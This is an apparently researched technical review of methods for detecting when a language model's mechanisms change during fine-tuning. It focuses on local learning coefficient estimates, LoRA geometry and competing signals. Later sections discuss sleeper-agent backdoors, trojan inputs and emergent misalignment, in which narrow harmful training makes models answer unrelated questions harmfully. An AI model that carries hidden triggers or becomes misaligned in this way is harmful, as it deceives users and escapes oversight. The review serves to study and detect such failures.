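Fine-tuning runs often leave few checkpoints to measure. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models for ten passes through the data and saved eight checkpoints of each, after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 passes. For GPT-4o, which the researchers could train only through OpenAI's service, they saved four. If an open model reorganized between the checkpoints at 2 and 4 passes, the research team could locate the change only to within a fifth of the run. Munn and Wei used even shorter runs, fine-tuning image classifiers for just 100 steps, in some cases on only 25 images.

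Researchers would have to save checkpoints every few steps to tell when a change happened within such a run. Storage need not be an obstacle, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small addition to the frozen weights. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the full matrix. The sampling still takes a lot of compute, because it has to run the whole model at every checkpoint.

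Dense checkpoints may not be enough to read stages from plateaus, because a run of a few hundred steps can end while the model is still moving from one solution to the next, leaving no plateau to mark. The choice of where to start the step count can also create or remove an early boundary, because the logarithmic step axis multiplies each slope by the step number. If the count restarts at the beginning of fine-tuning, slopes in the first few steps look small and the procedure may mark a pause that isn't there. If the count continues from step 143,000, the multiplier hardly changes over a short run.

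### How dataset size could trigger a change

The small size of fine-tuning datasets might also determine whether a reorganization happens at all. In the free energy formula, a more complex solution needs enough data to justify its higher LLC. Suppose a new mechanism lowers the loss by 0.02 per example but has an LLC 30 higher than the old one's. It has the lower free energy when

0.02 · n > 30 · log n

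or when n/log n is above 1,500. That happens at about 14,400 examples.

| Examples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher LLC | Preferred mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 256 | Old, by 156 |
| 14,000 | 280 | 286 | Old, by 6 |
| 14,400 | 288 | 287 | New, by 1 |
| 15,000 | 300 | 288 | New, by 12 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 297 | New, by 103 |

A Bayesian learner would keep the old mechanism with 10,000 examples but adopt the new one with 20,000. The threshold would fall to about 6,600 examples if the new mechanism lowered the loss by 0.04 per example, and rise to about 31,000 if it lowered the loss by only 0.01. Munn and Wei derive a similar threshold for choosing between pretrained checkpoints. When the new task has few examples, a simpler checkpoint can be the better choice even if its pretraining loss is higher.

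This is an idealized Bayesian illustration, and nobody has shown that gradient descent follows it. Even for a Bayesian learner, the calculation leaves out terms that don't grow with n, including the prior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that these terms can matter a lot when n is small, and that a different prior can delay or remove a transition. In fine-tuning, a natural prior would favour parameters close to the pretrained model. If the new mechanism is far enough from that model for the prior to add 50 to its free energy, the threshold rises from 14,400 to about 17,100.

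Repeated passes don't help a Bayesian learner either. A run that makes ten passes through 2,000 examples processes 20,000 examples, but n is still 2,000. The Bayesian learner would keep the old mechanism, whereas gradient descent might find the new one by training for longer.

### LoRA changes the parameter space

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. Many different pairs of B and A give the same product. For instance, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A doesn't change the predictions.

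*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) gives exact LLCs for products of this kind. The paper studies the query and key weights of an attention head, but the same algebra applies to LoRA if every change to the product affects the predictions. The rank of the product is the number of independent directions in which it acts. If each of the two factors has d × k weights and the product has full rank k, the LLC is (2dk − k²)/2. The table applies the paper's results to a 100 × 100 weight matrix.

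| What trains | Trainable weights | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, product of rank 8 | 1,600 | 768 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, product of rank 4 | 1,600 | 582 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, product of zero | 1,600 | 392 |

The first two rows can describe the same model with the same predictions, so an LLC measured on LoRA weights isn't comparable with one measured on the full matrix. The last two values apply where the unused columns of both factors are zero. Varadarajan and colleagues did not calculate the LLC for other pairs of factors with the same product.

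One of those other cases matters for fine-tuning, because LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A at random. With rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Suppose each has 100 numbers, and the loss is the squared change in their product since the checkpoint, so that every checkpoint is a minimum. If b is zero at the checkpoint, the loss at nearby values is the squared length of b times the squared length of a. Since a is not zero, only the 100 numbers in b are constrained, and the LLC is 50. Once b is no longer zero, the formula gives (200 − 1)/2 = 99.5.

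The exact LLC therefore jumps at the first training step, whatever the update does, while the estimated LLC rises more slowly. The table uses the formula for a quadratic loss, setting the length of a to 1 and γ/nβ to 0.01.

| Length of b | Exact LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 99.5 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 99.5 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 99 |

The estimate nearly doubles just because the update grows. On a plot, a reader could easily mistake this increase for a new mechanism forming early in fine-tuning. One way to avoid this problem is to add the product to W and sample the weights of the combined matrix. In this example, the LLC would then be 5,000 at every checkpoint.

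The LLC of LoRA weights also depends on the frozen part of the network. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, describe this dependence with a matrix called the forward-backward covariance. It combines the adapted layer's inputs with the sensitivity of the network's output to changes in that layer, and so shows which updates have a visible effect. If every low-rank update that matters has a visible effect, the LLC matches the known formula for low-rank products; otherwise it can differ.

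For example, suppose the layer's inputs vary in only 20 of 100 directions on the chosen data. The other 80 numbers in a have no effect, and the LLC of the rank-1 update is (100 + 20 − 1)/2 = 59.5 instead of 99.5. A more varied dataset would raise the LLC without any change to the weights. Ferry and colleagues also found large differences between layers in their experiments, so the same kind of update could have a different LLC in each layer. Their theory assumes that the network has a single output and responds linearly to the update, which is at best an approximation for a language model.

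LoRA can also produce a different kind of solution from full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA adds strong new directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices and that full fine-tuning does not. When they scaled these directions down after training, the models became significantly better at predicting pretraining data and lost little on the new task. So even after a researcher combines the weights, a curve from a LoRA run can't be used in place of one from full fine-tuning.

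### Strength and constraint

In theory, the LLC on fixed data should rise when a new mechanism constrains further weights, but not when existing constraints only become stronger. Suppose a model predicts a number with a bell curve of variance 1 centred on s·θ, where θ is a trained weight and s is a fixed strength. If the correct weight is θ*, the loss exceeds its minimum by

½ · s² · (θ − θ*)²

Changing s changes only the curvature, so the LLC is 1/2 for every s other than zero.

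An estimate at a finite temperature does respond to a constraint's strength. The curvature in this example is s², so the estimate is ½ · nβs²/(nβs² + γ). With γ = 1, the table compares a tenfold increase in the strength of an existing constraint with the appearance of a new one.

| Change in s | Rise in estimate at nβ = 100 | Rise in estimate at nβ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
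| From 0 to 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Reweighting would be hard to distinguish from a new constraint at the lower inverse temperature, but at the higher one the rise from reweighting almost disappears, while the rise from the new constraint remains. This suggests repeating the measurement at several inverse temperatures and trusting only a rise that persists.

The test works best when a clear gap in strength separates the constraints that matter from those that don't, and Pythia-1B had no such gap. Raising nβ makes the estimate sensitive to weaker constraints, which can also strengthen. At nβ = 10,000, a constraint that grows from 0.003 to 0.03 raises the estimate by the same 0.41. If a model has constraints of every strength, some will always be close to the cutoff, so general strengthening will raise the estimate at any usable nβ.

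The argument also has limits that better estimates would not remove. For example, the LLC can rise when training switches on a mechanism the model already had. Suppose the strength s is a trained weight and θ is a list of 100 weights that already encode a useful computation. While s is zero, only s is constrained and the LLC is 1/2. Once s moves away from zero, all 100 outputs constrain the weights and the LLC is 50. Training has changed little besides s, yet the LLC rises as much as if the whole computation were new. This counts as reorganization under the definition used here, because a component that had no effect now performs a computation. But someone who used the rise to date when the model learned the computation would get the wrong date.

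Fine-tuning can also replace one mechanism with another that has the same LLC. Suppose it moves a task from one head to another, and each head has 20 weights that are constrained only while the head is in use. The LLC is 10 before and after the shift. During the shift, it could rise to 20 if the two heads affect the outputs in different ways, or stay at 10 if a change in one can always offset a change in the other. At best, the whole-model curve would show a temporary peak, which widely spaced checkpoints could miss. Separate curves for the two heads would show the shift, with one falling from 10 to 0 and the other rising from 0 to 10.

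Constraints can also disappear without a visible change in what the model does. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the LLC estimate rose sharply each time the mouse learned a better strategy. After it had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimate gradually declined in every run, although the strategy barely changed. The paper's explanation is that training found simpler ways to represent the same strategy. The curve alone can't show whether such a simplification uses different components or only removes some redundant weights.

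Separate LLC curves for each head don't help when the new algorithm uses the same head as the old one. In the house-sales model, a late head could switch from attending to the last name to attending to the name labeled "seller". If both rules constrain the same number of the head's weights, the exact LLC can stay the same for both the head and the whole model. To detect the change, a researcher would have to check where the head attends, or swap the names in the notes and see which one it copies.

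## What has been measured during fine-tuning so far?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a curve of the LLC over the course of a language model's fine-tuning. Researchers have used singular learning theory to study models before fine-tuning and, in one case, a large model after it. They have also used other signals to find when changes happen during fine-tuning, but most of these signals track a model's answers or the path of its weights rather than its mechanisms.

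### The missing curve

In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its sampling methods to models with billions of parameters. It planned to use singular learning theory to predict how vulnerable models are to malicious fine-tuning and backdoor insertion. Its researchers also hoped to study *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until the input contains a trigger. The LLC curves in the review came from small transformers trained from scratch, and no curve for safety fine-tuning or sleeper agents seems to have followed.

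Computing power may not be the main obstacle. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements, even in large models. But consistency is weak evidence of a good measurement, since the sampler that Ji and colleagues tried on Pythia-1B ranked the components consistently even though it overshot.

*Interpreting Complexity* extends LLC estimation to single inputs. This makes it possible to flag trojan inputs, which are planted sequences that a language model has memorized. The method compares inputs with each other, so finding out when the model memorized a sequence would require repeating the estimate at successive checkpoints.

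The closest experiment to tracking the local learning coefficient during fine-tuning is still by Urdshals and Urdshals, who took a trained sorting model and trained it further on lists with smaller gaps between the numbers. The model had one layer and was not trained on text.

### Predicting how well a model will adapt

Munn and Wei wanted to know which pretrained checkpoint will give the best results after fine-tuning. They proposed the *downstream free energy*, which is the free energy of the region around a pretrained checkpoint, calculated with the loss on the new task. It is low when many parameter settings near the checkpoint do well on that task. With m examples of the new task, it is approximately

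m · K₁ + λ₁ · log m

Here K₁ is the region's lowest excess loss on the new task (how far the loss is above its lowest possible value), and λ₁ is the LLC on the new task.

Calculating this requires data from the new task, which developers may not have while they are pretraining a general model. Munn and Wei therefore proved an upper bound that replaces K₁ and λ₁ with their counterparts on the pretraining data, K₀ and λ₀. Divided by m, it is

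K₁ + λ₁ · (log m)/m ≤ M · K₀ + D + λ₀ · (log m)/m

M is the largest factor by which any example is more common in the new data than in the pretraining data. D reflects how much the right answers to the same inputs differ between the two datasets, and it is the same for every checkpoint.

Suppose house-sales notes make up 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, with the same right answers in both. Then M is 100 and D is 0. If the model's excess loss on the pretraining data is 0.02, the first term of the bound is 2, which is a very poor loss. The bound is this loose because all the model's pretraining errors could be on the notes. If the pretraining data contained no such notes, M would be infinite and the bound would give no information. Munn and Wei make the same point with a model pretrained only on pictures of horses and fine-tuned on cars.

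M also affects how much weight simplicity gets in the criterion. Suppose one checkpoint has an LLC 100 lower than another's but a pretraining loss 0.01 higher. The criterion ranks the simpler checkpoint higher for new tasks with up to about 117,000 examples when M is 1, but only up to about 650 when M is 100. For the narrow datasets common in fine-tuning, the criterion therefore comes close to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss.

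Munn and Wei pretrained ResNet-18 image classifiers on 64 classes of small photographs, using 17 combinations of learning rate, batch size and momentum with five seeds each, for a total of 85 models. They estimated each model's pretraining free energy by SGLD, then fine-tuned the model on classes it had not seen, either on 20 classes with 480 training images per class or on many small tasks with five classes and five images per class. The table shows how each of three measurements made before fine-tuning correlates with accuracy after it.

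| Measurement before fine-tuning | 20 new classes | Five classes, five images each |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity (how sharply the network's output varies with its input) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse (how tightly images of one class cluster inside the network) | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy was the best predictor in both cases, and its advantage was largest when the new task had little data. Experiments with a second network, VGG-16, and a second image collection gave similar results. The correlations don't prove that low free energy causes good adaptation, because the checkpoints were trained differently. A high learning rate could lower the free energy and separately make the features more useful.

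Munn and Wei's results can't show when a network changes during fine-tuning, because they tracked the free energy through pretraining but used only the final accuracy from each fine-tuning run. The runs also gave the network little opportunity to reorganize. On the 20-class task, training lasted 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 for a new output layer and 0.0001 for the rest of the network. The final accuracy therefore probably depended mostly on how useful the pretrained features already were.

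### Sampling around a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters

The largest application to a fine-tuned language model comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, into a reward model, whose scores developers use to train other models. The training data was 74,508 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled.

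Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this by rewriting answers in plainer styles. In its hard comparisons, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The fine-tuned model chose the better answer in 42.4% of these, which is below chance. In the easy comparisons, where length and formatting point to the better answer, it was right 87.6% of the time.

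Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities, which measure how a quantity would respond to a slight shift in the training data, to reduce this bias:

1. They sampled parameter settings around the finished model with SGLD and recorded the losses on the training pairs and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons.
2. For each training pair, they calculated how its loss varied together with the three benchmark losses. This estimates how giving the pair more weight would change the model's performance on each kind of comparison.
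3. They solved for weights that should lower the hard loss and raise the easy loss. A higher easy loss was part of the target because relying on length helps on the easy comparisons.
4. They trained a new reward model from Gemma on the reweighted data. About 5% of the pairs had received negative weights, and for these they swapped the better and worse answers.

Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

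The weights also helped explain a side effect. For requests that sound risky but deserve an answer, accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the drop came from the 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, because their average weight was only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points.

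These retraining experiments are good evidence that samples around a large fine-tuned model contain usable information about how its training data shaped it. They don't validate LLC estimates, even though susceptibilities and LLC estimates use the same kind of sampling. A susceptibility is a covariance, so, like the variance-based estimate, it needs no reference loss. A standard LLC estimate does need one, and an error in it can ruin the estimate without affecting a susceptibility.

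Reweighting with weights calculated on the 9B model also raised accuracy on the hard comparisons in other models, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone who wants to correct a bias can therefore calculate the weights once and reuse them. The results also suggest that, within the Gemma family, the weights mostly capture facts about the data that hold for any model trained on it, whereas dating a reorganization requires facts about one particular run.

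Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have good theoretical control over how well the SGLD samples represent the intended distribution. They also acknowledge that the calculation in step 3 is valid only for small changes, whereas they asked for changes about as large as the losses themselves. They took the direction of the reweighting from the theory, but had to find a suitable strength by trial and error.

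The study sampled around one finished checkpoint, so it has no curve over training. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 GPUs, and repeating it at 20 checkpoints would take about 40,000. Estimating only the LLC would take much less time, because it doesn't require a separate loss for every training pair. The study also measured accuracy rather than mechanisms, so the retrained model might have a new way of judging quality, or it might just have a weaker preference for length.

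### Stages in reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports LLC curves for this kind of training, but its network, which learns to steer a mouse to cheese, was not pretrained and began with random moves.

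It then went through up to three strategies. The table gives the average LLC estimate for each, over 25 runs.

| Strategy | LLC estimate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The researchers determined when the network changed strategy without using the LLC. The grid allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the network's behaviour in every one. They assigned a checkpoint to a strategy when the checkpoint's behaviour was close enough to that strategy's definition. In the run they describe in most detail, the LLC estimate rose rapidly at both changes of strategy.

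The rise in the estimate is more informative than its level. An estimate of 200 would be about one and a half standard deviations from the average for each of the second and third strategies, so it couldn't show which one a network was using. The researchers had also picked the training settings that gave the most runs with two changes. In some other settings, the network skipped the second strategy.

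The LLC wasn't needed to find these changes, because the network's shortfall in reward dropped sharply at the same points. The record also describes the network's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. The researchers suggest estimating the LLC for single layers in future work, to look for internal changes that don't show up in its behaviour. A pretrained model would be a harder test, since it may already contain much of what a better strategy needs, and training might only have to strengthen what is already there.

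### A turn in the path of the weights

The most studied abrupt change in fine-tuning is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a rank-1 LoRA and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

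The signal they re-examined is a turn in the path of the LoRA weights. Each of the two lists of numbers in a rank-1 LoRA gives the coordinates of a point that moves during training. At each step, the researchers draw one arrow from the point's current position to where it was five steps earlier and another to where it will be five steps later, then calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows. These examples use a point in a plane.

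| Position five steps earlier | Current position | Position five steps later | Cosine | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | Straight on |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | Right-angled turn |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | +1 | Complete reversal |

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, meaning the weights changed direction there. It did not spike in either later phase.

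The missing spike in the second phase is a problem for the signal, because the model's behaviour changed in that phase. The share of misaligned answers dropped sharply within five steps (40 examples) of the switch to safe advice. Rao and colleagues concluded that the turn does not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

A turn can also occur without a new mechanism. If fine-tuning first strengthens one existing head and then starts to strengthen another, the path bends even though both heads keep the same function. And if a new mechanism grows steadily in one direction, the cosine stays at −1 throughout. The signal can therefore produce both false alarms and misses, even without noise.

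Rao and colleagues also tracked the size of the gradient, using a larger LoRA. The gradient spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, where they changed the dataset. They regard the only other spike, at about step 200, as spurious. Gradients were smaller on the safe advice than on the risky advice, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist becoming misaligned. Safe advice may also be closer to what an instruction-tuned model already writes, so that training has less to correct.

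### When the dated event is an artifact

The sudden recovery in this experiment was partly an artifact, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the original data, the model became aligned almost immediately and stayed aligned even when the risky advice returned. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Checking an LLC curve against the original recovery would therefore have meant checking it partly against a change in answer length.

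Scoring answers against a cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the typical alignment score fell steadily from 50 to 10 over 400 steps, with nearly all answers within five points of it, the share below 30 would go from almost none to almost all in about 100 steps.

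*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* describes a similar effect in the probabilities of single tokens. Each test sentence has a correct completion with a close competitor, such as "shame" and "guilt". The researchers tracked a ranking score after every training step and saw it jump. A sudden rearrangement of the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, could not be the cause, because the jumps still occurred on several sentences when the researchers froze the embeddings and fine-tuned with LoRA.

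They traced the jumps to the *softmax*, the final step, which converts the model's raw scores into probabilities. Each point added to a token's raw score multiplies its relative weight by the same factor. Suppose training raises the correct token's raw score at a steady rate while the raw scores of 1,000 other tokens stay at 0.

| Raw score of the correct token | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
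| 0 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 4.92 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 2.96 |
| 6 | 28.7% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 74.9% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.04 |

The first four points of raw score add only five percentage points to the probability, and the next four add seventy. A plot of the probability would show a clear transition between raw scores of 4 and 8, although the loss falls smoothly and the model changes in the same way and at the same rate throughout.

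An LLC curve that stayed flat through such a jump could be correct, but the experiment with frozen embeddings rules out only one kind of reorganization. LoRA was still training other parts of the model, and their mechanisms could have changed without the change showing up in the ranking score.

### Different behaviours change at different times

*Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and mathematical data containing varying amounts of misaligned material, and tested every checkpoint for hallucination and malicious behaviour.

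On the medical data, hallucination rose early in training, and malicious behaviour rose about 18 to 22 checkpoints later, which is about 40 steps at one checkpoint every two steps. On the mathematical data, hallucination also rose, but malicious behaviour did not.

The gap makes it harder to say what an LLC curve should match. If the estimate moved when hallucination rose, the movement might be an early sign of the mechanism behind the malicious answers, or it might reflect a separate change that only affects accuracy. The mathematical runs show that hallucination can appear without malicious answers. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to find the components behind each behaviour and ablate them at checkpoints before and after the gap.

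Dating a change by the model's behaviour also involves sampling error. Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions, or 400 answers in total, at every checkpoint they tested. If 5% of those answers are misaligned, the standard error is about one percentage point, and a rise to 7% at the next checkpoint could easily be chance. The true error is probably larger, because answers to the same question are not independent tests.

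### Comparing features between checkpoints

Researchers writing in Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, have studied the fine-tuning of sleeper agents without using the LLC. They used a *dictionary*, which splits a model's internal activity into features much as a sparse autoencoder does. They fine-tuned the dictionary in stages, on different combinations of model and data, and looked at how the features changed. Because every version started from the same dictionary, they could follow a feature from one version to the next.

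A change in features is closer to a mechanism than a change in answers, since features describe what the model represents internally. But many features can change during fine-tuning for unrelated reasons. An earlier method, the crosscoder, found features connected with the sleeper agent's behaviour but could not separate them from many others that also differed between the models.

The work compares stages of fine-tuning and does not determine when the change happens within a run, but the researchers note that their method applies to any two checkpoints of the same model. If a relevant feature appears once and then stays, repeatedly halving the interval between checkpoints could locate when it appeared. With 64 checkpoints, that would take about six comparisons after the first. This search could miss a feature that appears and then vanishes.

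### How these signals compare with the LLC

The signals differ greatly in how much computation they take and in what a researcher has to know before using them.

| Signal | Extra work at each checkpoint | What the researcher must choose first | What a movement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate | A sampling run through the whole model | A dataset and loss, and the sampler's settings | The loss tolerates changes to the weights more or less than before |
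| Turn in the LoRA weights | Almost none | The number of steps to look back and ahead | The weights changed course |
| Size of the gradient | Almost none, since training calculates it anyway | Nothing | The training data call for larger or smaller corrections |
| Judged answers | Hundreds of answers, each with a rating | The behaviours and the questions | The model answers those questions differently |
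| Ranking of two tokens | One prediction per sentence | The right token and its competitor | One output gained on another |
| Dictionary features | Further training of the dictionary | The data on which to compare features | The model's internal activity changed |

For a LoRA run, the natural baseline for the LLC is a turn in the path of the weights. Checking for a turn takes only a few multiplications on saved weights, so it can be done at every step, whereas a single LLC estimate for a large model can take hours. To improve on this baseline, an LLC curve would have to show changes that the path of the weights doesn't, or at least help rule out some of the baseline's false alarms. Nobody has tested whether it can do either.

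Unlike judging answers, estimating the LLC doesn't require anyone to name a behaviour beforehand. In the medical runs, a researcher who tested only for malicious answers would have seen no change for about 40 steps after hallucination began to rise. An LLC estimate on the right data might detect a change that no one had thought to test for, though someone would still have to choose that data.

Two signals can also move together for a trivial reason. The gradient spiked whenever Rao and colleagues switched datasets, and an LLC estimate on the current training data could jump at the same steps even if the weights did not change. Agreement between those two curves would therefore not be evidence of a new mechanism. It would be more informative if the model's answers changed at the same steps as an LLC estimate on a fixed dataset.

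Even so, reweighting could change both. Of the signals in the table, only the dictionary features directly show the model's internal activity, but a feature can become active because an existing mechanism grew stronger. Ablations before and after the date in question would still be needed to show whether the mechanism itself had changed.
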